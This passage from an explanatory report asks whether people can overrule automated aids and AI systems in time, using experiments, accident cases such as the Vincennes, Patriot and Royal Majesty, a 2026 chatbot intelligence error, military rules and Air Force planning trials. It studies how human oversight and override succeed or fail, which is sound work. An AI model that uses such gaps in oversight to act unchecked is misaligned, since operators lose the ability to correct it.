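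How long the benefit lasts is uncertain. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey varied how long people worked with an aid before it failed and whether the failure was the aid's first or second. They report that failures had a stronger effect than good experiences with the aid. This is encouraging for trainers, who can stage more failures in an afternoon than an operator may meet in years, but months without a failure could still reduce the benefit.

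Because the effect is specific, a training course needs to include several kinds of failure. The ferry's supervisor should practise with a vessel missing from the aid's traffic picture, a recommended turn in the wrong direction, and a position that has drifted. Real events can supply others. Grindley and colleagues' drone pilots started nine interventions themselves: three dealt with bad weather, three dealt with a fault that the system had not yet reported, two corrected the crew's own input errors, and one avoided other aircraft.

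### Manual practice and known weaknesses

Operators who rarely do a task by hand may lose the ability to do it. *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems* cites the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, which investigators attributed partly to a lack of training in manual flying at high altitude. Guidelines now recommend that pilots fly by hand regularly. This advice is sensible, but it is based on experience from accidents, not on a controlled trial of how much practice is enough.

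A comparison between two experiments offers weak evidence that practice alone may not improve takeover much. In Griffiths and colleagues' experiment, students spent an hour judging pairs of aircraft before the main task. They took over about as well as an earlier group that used the same automation without this practice. The students were not randomly assigned to the two experiments, and giving beginners an hour of practice differs from preventing the decay of an old skill. Still, finding a conflict while automation handles everything else seems to require more than skill at spotting conflicts when asked.

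Designers can also reduce the skill that a takeover demands. Porathe doubts that remote operators who have not handled ships for a long time could steer one fully by hand. They might do better if they set a heading and speed, or dragged points on a planned route, and the automation worked out the rudder and engine commands. This helps only if those parts of the system still work.

Teaching operators the aid's known weaknesses takes few resources and gives them something definite to look for. Operators who know that the aid cannot recognise a diver's flag can watch for one, whereas a general warning that the aid may make mistakes applies to every moment of a shift. In Bahner and colleagues' experiment, the participants who only received information got a vague warning, so their results do not rule out a benefit from specific teaching. It is unknown whether West Point's training helped its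 cadets in this way.

An organisation's rules can strengthen or undo its training. For example, an operator who has learned to question an aid still needs permission to overrule it. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* compares the US Army's use of the Patriot missile system with the US Navy's use of Aegis, and identifies training, processes and policies as influences on automation bias.

### Fewer vessels, shorter watches and a second person

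An operator who supervises fewer vessels looks at each one more often and is less likely to be busy when one needs help. In the ferry experiment, operators who had 20 seconds to act and received no takeover request were late in one session out of four with one ferry and in every session with three. Traffic was also busier in the three-ferry sessions, which may explain part of the difference.

Suppose each ship needs two minutes of its operator's attention twice an hour, at random times. If an operator has six ships, the other five take up 20 minutes an hour, so about a third of new problems arise while the operator is dealing with another ship. With three ships per operator, the figure falls to about 13%, but the same fleet needs twice as many operators.

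A fixed limit on ships per operator would waste staff on quiet stretches of ocean. Porathe describes plans from an early European research project in which one operator would watch six ships on the open ocean, fewer in complicated waters and probably just one during mooring. The automation would also allow different response times. An operator watching one ship in a harbour might have to respond within seconds, while one watching six at sea would have minutes. These numbers are planning assumptions, and nobody has tested takeovers at each staffing level.

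Shorter watches should help because attention declines over time. Hinss and colleagues cite experiments in which attention had worsened after 20 minutes of driving and after 35 minutes of a laboratory task. In another experiment, people became slower at simulated air traffic control after about an hour. Switching between tasks also gets harder over time, which matters to anyone moving between several ferries.

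In the 35-minute experiment, tiredness impaired the attention that people direct deliberately but not the attention that a sudden sound or flash attracts. If that holds in control rooms, tired operators would still notice most alarms but would scan less well for hazards that trigger no alarm. Tiredness also affected train drivers in simulated eight-hour shifts, who braked more than necessary when moderately tired and more often failed to act when extremely tired.

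This evidence is about attention and ordinary work, not takeover from a failing aid. In the ferry experiment, takeover time did not clearly differ between five and 30 minutes of watching. Shorter watches also mean more handovers. An eight-hour shift has three with two-hour watches and 15 with half-hour ones. If each new operator needed three minutes to understand the situation, as captains do when called to the bridge, weak supervision would rise from nine minutes a shift to 45. Letting the two operators overlap for a few minutes would avoid much of this but require extra staff.

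Adding a second person does not guarantee a second check. The review of complacency and bias found that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals. Hinss and colleagues describe a crash in Florida in which the pilot, co-pilot and flight engineer all concentrated on a broken light bulb and none noticed that the aircraft was descending.

A person assigned to challenge the aid might do better, especially with evidence that the operator isn't using. The challenger could watch the camera while the operator watches the map, with instructions to ask which vessel the aid has missed. All nine of Grindley and colleagues' drone pilots worked in crews during the incidents they described, so crews can manage interventions. But the researchers asked only about incidents that ended without a crash and had no lone pilots for comparison, so the value of an assigned challenger is still a guess.

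### Which measures help in under 30 seconds?

This section ranks changes by how strongly the evidence shows that they improve takeover. A change tested in a large experiment on agreement with advice can therefore rank below one tested in a smaller experiment that measured late takeovers.

| Rank | Measure | Best evidence | What it measured | Useful in under 30 seconds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lower degree of automation | Nine experiments in the meta-analysis, and 204 students (Griffiths and colleagues) | Takeover, mostly by students | Yes |
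| 2 | Takeover request | Ferry experiment, three ferries and 20 seconds | Takeover | Yes, if the system detects the problem |
| 3 | Fewer vessels per operator | Ferry experiment, one ferry or three | Takeover, with traffic also varying | Yes |
| 4 | Earlier alert or holding action | Ferry experiment, 20 or 60 seconds | Takeover with more time, not the measure itself | Yes, by lengthening the budget |
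| 5 | Practice with failures | 24 people in process control (Bahner and colleagues) | Omission errors | Probably |
| 6 | Judgement before advice | 316 people solving medicine puzzles | Agreement with bad advice | Rarely |
| 7 | Adaptive automation | 14 controllers (Di Flumeri and colleagues) | Brain signals and gaze | Only as preparation |
| 8 | Shorter watches | Attention experiments (Hinss and colleagues) | Attention and response times | Possibly |
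| 9 | Manual practice | Accident experience, and two groups of students | Takeover, with no visible gain from an extra hour | Unknown |
| 10 | Teaching known weaknesses | No direct trial of specific teaching | Nothing directly | Possibly |
| 11 | Assigned challenger | No direct trial | Nothing directly | Only if already watching |

When an operator has less than 30 seconds to take over, a measure has to take effect before the hazard appears or work without the operator. The 12.1 seconds that students saved with less automation would be more than half of a 20-second limit. A request can save the time spent searching, and an automatic reduction in speed can add seconds while the operator is still looking for the joystick. But writing down a first judgement or discussing the advice with a colleague uses up the available time, and the controllers' adaptive system re-evaluated its settings only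 every five minutes.

The missed workboat remains the hardest case, because a ferry that hasn't detected a hazard will neither sound an alert nor slow down. The supervisor then depends on watching few enough ferries to see the workboat, and on having practised with an aid that gives no alert. The service operator can also set a lower speed for ferries throughout the harbour, which gives the supervisor more time whether or not the aid has detected the hazard.

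## What happened when people had to overrule a system in real operations?

In the five cases below, people corrected the mistake in time only once, when American officials called off the boarding of a Chinese ship in 2026. The other four ended with an aircraft shot down or a ship aground, and the crew with the most time did no better than the rest.

| Case | What went wrong | Time available | Step of the takeover |
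|---|---|---|---|
| USS Vincennes, 1988 | The crew acted against correct altitude data | About 3 minutes 40 seconds | Diagnosis failed |
| Patriot and the Tornado, 2003 | The system labelled a British jet as a missile | About 1 minute | Diagnosis failed |
| Patriot and the F/A-18, 2003 | An order to get ready caused a launch | Not published | Diagnosis failed |
| Royal Majesty, 1995 | The navigation system fell back on estimated positions | More than a day | Noticing failed |
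| Chinese ship, 2026 | A chatbot misidentified the cargo | Not published | Override worked, at a late stage |

### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes fired two missiles at Iran Air Flight 655, a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas to Dubai with some 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system had tracked the airliner since take-off. The recordings in the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) show it climbing steadily inside a commercial air corridor and sending a civilian transponder code, but the crew believed it was an Iranian F-14 fighter diving towards them.

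Admiral William Crowe, who reviewed the inquiry as chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted that Aegis could not identify types of aircraft. It supplied the altitude, speed, course and transponder code, and people had to work out what the aircraft was. Kahn and colleagues therefore overstate what the system did when they write that the crew rejected a correct identification by Aegis.

The F-14 label came from a separate readout of transponder codes. An operator selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas, which was also a military airfield, and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The readout's search area did not move with the aircraft, so it stayed near the airfield and picked up a military code, probably from an aircraft on the ground. The ship's intelligence linked that code to Iranian F-14s, and the operator announced a possible F-14. The code soon disappeared, and the main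 system never recorded it, but the crew kept the F-14 label.

The altitude reports are harder to explain. They were correct until the airliner was about 15 nautical miles away, when the crew member who coordinated tactical information began calling out that it was descending. Several others later remembered low altitudes too.

| Distance from the ship | Altitude in the recordings | Altitude one operator remembered |
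|---|---|---|
| 22 nautical miles | 9,200 feet | 10,300 feet |
| 15 nautical miles | 11,000 feet | 7,700 feet |
| 10 nautical miles | 12,950 feet | 7,800 feet |

Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, considered two explanations. Under stress, the coordinator may have unconsciously distorted the data to fit an attack he expected. Or he may have confused altitude with range, or called out only the range and listeners mistook it for altitude. The range kept falling, so they would have thought the aircraft was descending.

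The officer who advised the captain on air threats could have caught the error by looking at his console, which showed the altitude rising. He passed the reports on without checking because he trusted the people who made them. Captain Will Rogers was concentrating on a gun battle with Iranian small boats. One gun had jammed, and the ship was turning so hard at 30 knots that books and equipment fell off the consoles. The large screens Rogers used could not show live altitude. One officer stood up and said the aircraft might be commercial, and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge it.

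Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire. He had planned to fire when it was 20 miles away but held off, partly because it was sending out no radar signals. The first report that it was descending came 20 to 30 seconds before his decision.

Recent experience also made a warplane seem more likely. In the previous month, American ships in the area had issued 150 challenges, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. Crews challenged the aircraft that worried them, so these figures don't measure overall air traffic. More than 1,000 commercial flights crossed the Gulf each week.

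A second American warship, USS Sides, was tracking the same aircraft from about 18 miles away. Two of its crew took it for a pilgrim flight, and its captain judged that it was no threat. He decided this partly because it would pass far from his ship and because an F-14 could do little harm to a ship, so he may not have recognised it as an airliner. He was not also fighting off small boats, but he and his crew reached a safer conclusion with similar data and no more time.

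The reviewing officers disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. General George Crist of Central Command thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal. Crowe thought it probably wasn't decisive, because an unidentified aircraft was still heading for the ship and ignoring its warnings. Fogarty took a middle position, that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the combat system's data.

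The main error was in human judgement. The people in the control room listened to one another and stopped checking the Aegis display. None of them decided that Aegis was wrong, so this was not algorithm aversion in the usual sense.

### Patriot batteries, 2003

The Patriot is a US Army air defence system that tracks, classifies and can shoot down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator approves. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley (2017) describes both modes in *Patriot Wars*, drawing on more than 35 years as an engineering psychologist. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two friendly jets, killing three aircrew.

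Late on 22 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's display marked it as an anti-radiation missile (a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters) heading straight for the battery. The battery's crew queried the aircraft's transponder and got no answer. They had about one minute to decide, and fired.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) concludes that the Patriot system would probably have stopped classifying the jet as an anti-radiation missile if the Patriot crew had waited, because the jet's flight path was changing. The crew could not have known that, and if the target had been a real missile, waiting could have killed them.

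The crew also had very little information that could have contradicted the display. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably in its power supply, that the cockpit did not show. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted transponder mode that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The software's definition of an anti-radiation missile covered types from around the world, not just those Iraq was known to have, and was broad enough to fit a jet coming in to land.

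Training made the crew less likely to question the label. The Army had taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but had given them little practice in spotting false alarms. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes a briefing in which the Army admitted that officers had spent 12 years training mainly against ballistic missiles. Some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the air had declined.

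The American and British accounts emphasize different causes. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and found that the crew had followed procedures. The British board listed eight contributing factors, five of which concerned Patriot's software, rules, training or equipment. The accounts are compatible, since a working transponder would have prevented the shooting and a crew with better information might have prevented it too.

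After the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before the system fired. According to Hawley, they kept the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so nothing could launch until somebody readied a launcher.

In April, radio interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing the battalion ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He wanted only to prepare, but the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. With no ballistic missile to hit, the interceptor's seeker picked up a US Navy F/A-18 instead.

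The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports a different version, from Central Command, in which operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile. In both versions, people believed in a missile that did not exist. Only Hawley explains how an order to prepare led to a launch, but he published his account 14 years after the event.

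If he is right, the new precaution removed a decision it was meant to protect. The launchers officially needed human consent, but in practice a routine order counted as consent, and the officer who gave it either did not know the batteries' mode or had forgotten it. A clear mode display should reduce this kind of confusion.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reports that Patriot engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, with eight confirmed successes and one probable. Patriot units also shot down two friendly jets. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, so the units shot down roughly one friendly flight in 20,000, but these made up two of their 11 engagements, or 18%. When nearly everything in the sky is friendly, even very rare labelling errors can account for a large share of the alarms, and a crew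 that has practised only against real missiles will not expect that.

### Royal Majesty, 1995

The officers of the cruise ship Royal Majesty had far more time. The ship left Bermuda for Boston on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people on board and ran aground near Nantucket the following evening, about 17 miles from where the officers thought it was. Nobody died. *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), puts the damage and lost revenue at about $7 million.

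About 52 minutes after departure, the cable to the satellite navigation antenna came loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates the ship's position from its course and speed. According to the NTSB (1997), the autopilot's software could not detect this change, so it stopped correcting for wind and current, and the ship drifted slowly west of its track.

The receiver signalled the change, but not in a way that would catch a busy officer's attention. An article in Revista Marítima Brasileira (2001) describes an alarm about as loud as a wristwatch's, which lasted a second or two. After that, the only sign was "DR" on the screen, in smaller letters than the position. BoatTest's *The Plight of M/V Royal Majesty* adds that the alarm sounded while the crew were busy leaving the harbour.

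The crew had several more chances to notice. Professional Mariner's *Automated out of the loop and onto a shoal, Part II* recounts that a shallow-water alarm would have sounded as the ship crossed two earlier shoals, but the crew had left it set to zero metres instead of three. According to another Professional Mariner article, the lookouts reported high red lights, which nobody mentioned to the captain when he came to the bridge. A lookout then reported "blue and white water dead ahead", a sign of shallows, and the second officer acknowledged the report but did nothing.

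After the grounding, the crew quickly plotted their true position with Loran-C, a radio navigation system that did not depend on satellites. The radar, set to a longer range, showed the coast of Nantucket about ten miles away. The officers could have made either check earlier.

The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1997) gives the probable cause as the officers' overreliance on the bridge's automated features. That fits an omission error, but the lookouts' reports complicate this because they gave the second officer a warning that still had to be interpreted. Somebody who believes the ship is in deep water may dismiss a patch of odd-coloured sea. The NTSB (1997) also names weak international standards for training and bridge system design as contributing factors.

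A similar grounding shows that a poor check can fail to reveal a false position. The Nautical Institute's *Cross Checking Positions* describes a ship that followed one course for more than 30 hours while its electronic chart took positions from a receiver in dead reckoning mode. The navigators twice took a position from a point of land, and both times it appeared to agree with the false track.

### The Chinese ship, 2026

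In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, the US military received an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode that September in CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. Four people familiar with the episode told CNN about the report and a plan to intercept the ship. The military has not published an account.

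According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to a Chinese ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The military sent up aircraft, and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials rechecked the underlying intelligence and found the error. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying.

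The analyst was best placed to override the chatbot but accepted its answer. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, and circulated it. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* notes that military decision-makers are used to treating such reports as reliable.

The format mattered because readers use it to judge how the contents were produced. A standard report suggests that a trained analyst has compared the sources and stands behind the conclusion. The claim about the cargo appeared under the usual headings and in the usual language, so it looked like any other finding, whereas in a chat window readers would have seen that it came from a chatbot. The officials who received the report apparently did not know they were relying on a decision aid, so they had no reason to ask what sources it had used or how certain the claim was.

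The West Point cadets treated AI and human advisers much alike, but were more cautious with an adviser still in testing. If officials behave the same way, a label saying "written with AI" might not have helped much, and a note that nobody had checked the chatbot's reading of the manifest would have been more useful.

The override worked, but it is hard to say how close it came to failing, because the published accounts do not explain what made officials look again. The safeguard is more likely to work next time if a rule required the second look than if one official happened to have doubts. The type of operation also helped, because commanders can recall aircraft and a boarding party until the last moment. A Patriot crew with one minute to decide has no comparable chance to recheck the sources.

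### The Minab school strike, 2026

Even less is settled about a strike that killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, Iran, during the same war. "How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI" (Newsweek, November 2026) describes claims that outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI were to blame. The Pentagon had released no findings by 26 November. Palantir, which makes the Maven system, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault ("Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery", Outlook India, September 2026).

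Nobody can say which step of a takeover failed, or whether an AI error was involved, until investigators publish what the system showed, who checked it and how long they had.

### What accident records add and leave out

The experiments in earlier sections mostly tested one person using one aid. In real operations, the mistake often reached the decision-maker through somebody else. Captain Rogers heard the false altitude from an adviser who had heard it from another operator, and the officials in 2026 read a chatbot's error under an analyst's name. Testing how well each person checks a screen would miss this problem, because the person with the authority to act may never see the screen.

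The cases also suggest that having more time helps only after somebody has noticed the problem. In the ferry experiment, nobody who had 60 seconds took over too late, but the participants had instructions to keep watching. The Royal Majesty's officers had more than a day, but they did not know that anything needed their attention.

But accident cases can't show how often people fail. We know of two occasions in 2003 when Patriot mislabelled a threat and a friendly jet was lost. If crews had also recognised 18 other false labels and held their fire, the failure rate would be 10% instead of 100%, yet the public record could look the same. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of close calls with Patriot in the 1991 Gulf War, but these don't establish how many there were. We know about the Chinese ship only because people talked to reporters.

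People's memories are a poor substitute for recordings. Some of the Vincennes crew remembered the airliner at 7,800 feet, and Fogarty traced one of these memories to the plane's altitude 33 seconds after the missile hit, when the wreckage was falling. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that Crowe at first told the public the plane was diving and outside its usual corridor. Without the ship's data tapes, that might still be the accepted account. Even with the tapes, investigators could not recover what the captain and his air-warfare adviser did at their consoles.

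Hindsight also makes the false reports easier to recognize than they were at the time. Fogarty lists 16 reasons behind the captain's decision to fire, and a reader of the inquiry knows that the reports of a military code and a descent were false. In the control room, those reports sounded like all the others, and the officer's remark about a commercial aircraft stands out now because he was right.

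Hawley argues that hindsight bias also affected the F/A-18 inquiry. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who had ordered the launchers to ready status, because it thought he had enough evidence to abort the interceptor in flight. But the crews believed they were shooting at a ballistic missile. A fairer test would show the same displays to other crews, without telling them the outcome, and count how many chose to abort.

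## Is a human who can take over a sufficient safeguard?

Governments usually respond to worries about decision aids by promising that a person will stay in control. Whether that is enough depends on what the person can do in the time available, which the rules mostly do not specify.

### What the rules require

The main US rule is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The display must distinguish the operator's actions from the system's, show the system's status, and give trained operators clear procedures for switching functions on and off. A weapon that cannot complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended must stop the attack or get more input from the operator.

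These are sensible requirements for a takeover, but the directive's policy section sets no minimum time for one. Liang (2026) points out in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that "appropriate levels" has also lacked a clear definition.

The directive does not apply to unarmed vehicles or to systems that are not weapons. It therefore does not seem to cover an aid such as Maven, which helps staff choose targets, even if it covers the missile they fire. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the software that links sensors to weapons as a weapon system in its own right.

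The directive normally requires three senior officials to approve autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. It exempts supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, provided they target objects such as missiles and not people. An essay in War on the Rocks notes that automated air defences act within narrow limits that people set in advance, which may be one reason for the exemption. But their operators have the least time to step in, so the exemption relies on human supervision where it is probably weakest.

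On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed", again without specifying how quickly. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the early September deadline. Military Times still cited the 2023 version of the directive when it covered a congressional hearing that month.

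Other US policy is moving towards a veto arrangement. Bloomberg News' *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* describes unpublished targeting doctrine from April 2026 in which AI is expected to start actions while people monitor it. According to the doctrine, a person currently starts the action. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

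According to Liang, the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill would require ways to intervene or terminate, a fail-safe that allows manual control, adequate monitoring data, and records of how a system selected its targets. It would also create a repository of failures and near misses, which would help because the accident record mostly leaves out successful takeovers. The House version leaves more to the Pentagon, and Liang considered the Senate text's final passage uncertain.

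The 2023 *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* covers military AI in general, so it includes aids that only give advice. Endorsing states agree that people who use these systems, or approve their use, should have enough training to understand the systems' limits and reduce the risk of automation bias. They also agree on safeguards such as the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

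The Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* stresses that the declaration is not legally binding. As of March 2024, 54 states had endorsed it, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). Agreement has since become harder. At a summit in Spain in February 2026, about a third of attending countries backed a separate declaration on military AI, but the United States and China did not (Waldersee, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*).

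The International Maritime Organization's code for autonomous ships, which took effect in July 2026, is also non-mandatory. Its draft backed up the human override with an automatic fallback state that still works when nobody responds. The US directive has a similar provision for a weapon that cannot complete an attack as intended, so neither document relies on human takeover alone.

Putting such rules into practice takes staff. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, found that the Pentagon's responsible AI division had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026. By April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's responsible AI plan were incomplete, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026).

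The auditors also surveyed officials from ten military AI projects, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment (KJZZ, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026). Ten out of more than 300 projects is a small sample, and some of the ten were at an early stage. Still, a supervisor is unlikely to learn about a new weakness in an aid if nobody collects its errors.

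### Why keep a person in charge?

In *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) give people three roles in the use of weapons: people should catch failures, answer for the outcome, and ensure that a moral agent makes the decision to use force.

The argument that a human can catch an AI system's failures depends on people and machines making different mistakes. Research on adversarial examples has found inputs that fool an AI system but that people recognise easily. People can also use knowledge that nobody built into the system. In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov decided not to pass on a computerised warning of an American missile launch because he believed, correctly, that it was false. In *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, Keating (2026) suggests that people who want a human in the loop have someone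 like Petrov in mind.

The September congressional hearing opened with another example. In 2004, an American squad leader in Kirkuk, Nick Ellison, came across two young men firing a machine gun from a car. He saw panic on one man's face and told his soldiers to hold fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding.

People add an independent check only if they can see something besides the aid's output. Ellison was looking at the men themselves. An officer who sees only a name, a location and a score on a target list has no comparable evidence, and might reject none of the targets because nothing on the screen looks wrong.

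Trained users can also be fairly good at telling right recommendations from wrong ones. West Point cadets followed only about one in 12 wrong recommendations on a task where they could check the advice, although nobody knows whether their training was the reason.

Responsibility is easier to preserve than the ability to catch errors. If an officer must approve every strike, an inquiry can identify who approved a bad one, even if that officer had no realistic chance of spotting the mistake. The threat of blame might encourage careful checking, but it can also discourage overrides. Amoroso and colleagues cite the argument that an operator who wrongly overrides an aid will be held personally responsible, while one who follows bad advice can blame the AI.

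Suppose an operator expects five times as much blame for wrongly overriding the aid as for wrongly following it. If they wanted only to minimise expected blame, they would override only when the chance that the aid was wrong exceeded 5/6, or 83%. If the blame were equal, the threshold would be 50%. A commander who wants takeovers to happen in time therefore has to protect operators from blame when they make a reasonable takeover that proves unnecessary.

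### The Air Force planning trials

The argument for giving machines more of the work is strongest when people are too slow or make more mistakes than machines do. The US Air Force gathered evidence on this in 2025 in a series of trials called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Software proposed courses of action, or outline plans, for a commander to choose from.

| | DASH-2, summer 2025 | DASH-3, September 2025 |
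|---|---|---|
| Task | Match an aircraft or other platform and a weapon to a target | Respond to varied battle-management problems |
| Time taken by people | About 16 minutes | About 19 minutes |
| Time taken by software | About 8 seconds | Up to 90% less |
| Quality of plans | Some of the software's plans were not viable | 97% viable for the best tool, 48% for people |

In DASH-2, the software produced ten plans and the human team produced three. Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force told The War Zone (*Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*) that some of the software's plans needed correction. One kind of mistake was to choose a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud. Claude concluded that, for the foreseeable future, a person would have to check the plans.

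Checking uses up some of the time saved. The software finished nearly 16 minutes sooner, but a planner who checked all ten plans would lose that saving if each check took more than about 95 seconds. A commander might need only one good plan and could stop checking after finding it, but generating more plans than anyone needs can still create more work for the person responsible for them.

In the Air Force's DASH-3 experiment, software from six companies and military personnel from the United States, Britain and Canada worked on the same kinds of problem. These were planning airstrikes, rerouting aircraft whose base had been damaged, investigating a strange electromagnetic signal and protecting a drifting Navy ship. The Air Force judged whether each plan was viable and tactically valid. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*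 gives no details of who scored the plans or whether the scorers knew which ones came from a machine.

Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the work, told Breaking Defense that the comparison had caveats. The organisers had deliberately put people under stress and outside their normal training. Most knew air operations, but the problems also involved other areas, and one junior participant had no experience of electronic warfare. Because the software was not cleared for classified networks, everyone used unclassified imitations of the systems and data that the military staff knew.

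The human teams and the software both received about 20 pages of background documents. People forgot or misremembered some details under pressure, while the best software kept all of them. Its developers had also standardised the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form the software could use, but nobody did equivalent preparation for the human teams.

The headline comparison is also uneven, because 97% was the best result among six tools, while 48% apparently covers the human plans as a group. It would be fairer to compare the best human team with the best tool, or the average team with the average tool. Even so, a gap of 49 percentage points is too large to dismiss, and newer models would probably plan better than those of 2025. Ohlund said that none of the six tools was ready for operational use, and that generating plans is only one of 13 steps towards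 an executable order.

The trials measured planning, so they do not show whether people accept bad advice or regain control in time. With the best tool, about one plan in 33 was not viable, and nobody tested whether the planners could spot it. The 48% result gives some reason to doubt that they could, since people who struggle to write a valid plan in 19 minutes may also struggle to recognise an invalid one in less time. But recognising a mistake is often easier than writing a good plan, especially when the mistake is as concrete as using an infrared weapon under cloud.

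Faster software does not always give people more time. A nuclear missile usually takes less than 30 minutes to arrive, and supporters of AI in early warning hope that faster detection will give leaders more of that time to decide. Amoroso and colleagues reply that officers would have to spend extra time checking the AI's warning, because a single false alarm could be catastrophic. If AI detected a launch two minutes sooner but its warning took three minutes longer to verify than a conventional one, leaders would lose a minute. Nobody has published such timings, so it is not known whether AI would leave leaders with more time or less.

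### When approval is only nominal

At the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's September 2026 hearing, witnesses questioned whether human approval amounts to control. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, said, "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." She doubted that one person supervising several systems could recognise a wrong recommendation and intervene soon enough. She also said that AI had cut the time taken for some decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes.

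Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, warned against judging a system only by how autonomous it is. Statistical AI can give very different answers after a small change in its input, so its mistakes may be hard to anticipate. That would limit the value of teaching operators an aid's known weaknesses, because the aid might fail on a case that looks almost the same as one it handled correctly.

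The witnesses gave arguments and examples but no rate of failed takeovers. Several wanted the Pentagon to collect the missing data. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, proposed reviews after operations to check whether AI-assisted systems had identified targets correctly. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA wanted the Pentagon's annual reports on civilian casualties to record any involvement of AI.

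Scholars and campaigners use the term "meaningful human control" for what an approval button may lack. Faris (2026), in *Algorithmic Targeting in the Iranian–Israeli Confrontation*, traces its development to the campaign group Article 36 and defines it as informed, deliberate choices about lethal force, made with adequate time and data. Annett and Giordano emphasise the ability to understand, challenge and override what a system produces. Across these definitions, there are roughly three conditions:

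- **Understanding:** the operator knows enough about the situation and the aid to judge whether its advice is sound.
- **Time:** the operator can make that judgement before the advice takes effect.
- **Capacity to intervene:** the controls work, and the operator has the authority to use them without punishment for a reasonable override.

A human who can take over is a sufficient safeguard only if they have enough time, enough information, and the freedom to reject the AI's advice. The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado could have refused to fire, but they had a minute to decide and almost no independent information. The officials who received the false report on a Chinese ship had time to recheck it, but apparently didn't know that an AI system had produced it. An operator who understands the problem and has plenty of time can still fail if a superior judges their performance by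 how much advice they approve.

Israeli personnel anonymously told +972 Magazine about pressure to produce targets in Gaza. They said automation had raised the number they could generate from 50 a year to 100 a day, and that superiors judged them by their output. One source described spending about 20 seconds on each person marked by an AI system called Lavender, mainly to check that the target was male. The system reportedly made errors in about 10% of cases.

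Amoroso and colleagues distinguish time shortages caused by the threat itself, such as a missile in flight, from those that commanders create by demanding more output. An organisation can remove the second kind by adding reviewers, accepting fewer targets or no longer rewarding speed.

### How many reviewers would it take?

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an aid produces 80 recommendations an hour and one officer must approve or reject each of them, which leaves 45 seconds for each. If a proper review takes three minutes, the officer can properly review only 20 and must approve, reject or delay the other 60 without one. If four of the 80 are wrong and the officer picks which ones to review at random, the officer will properly review only one of the four on average.

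The number of reviewers needed to keep up is at least

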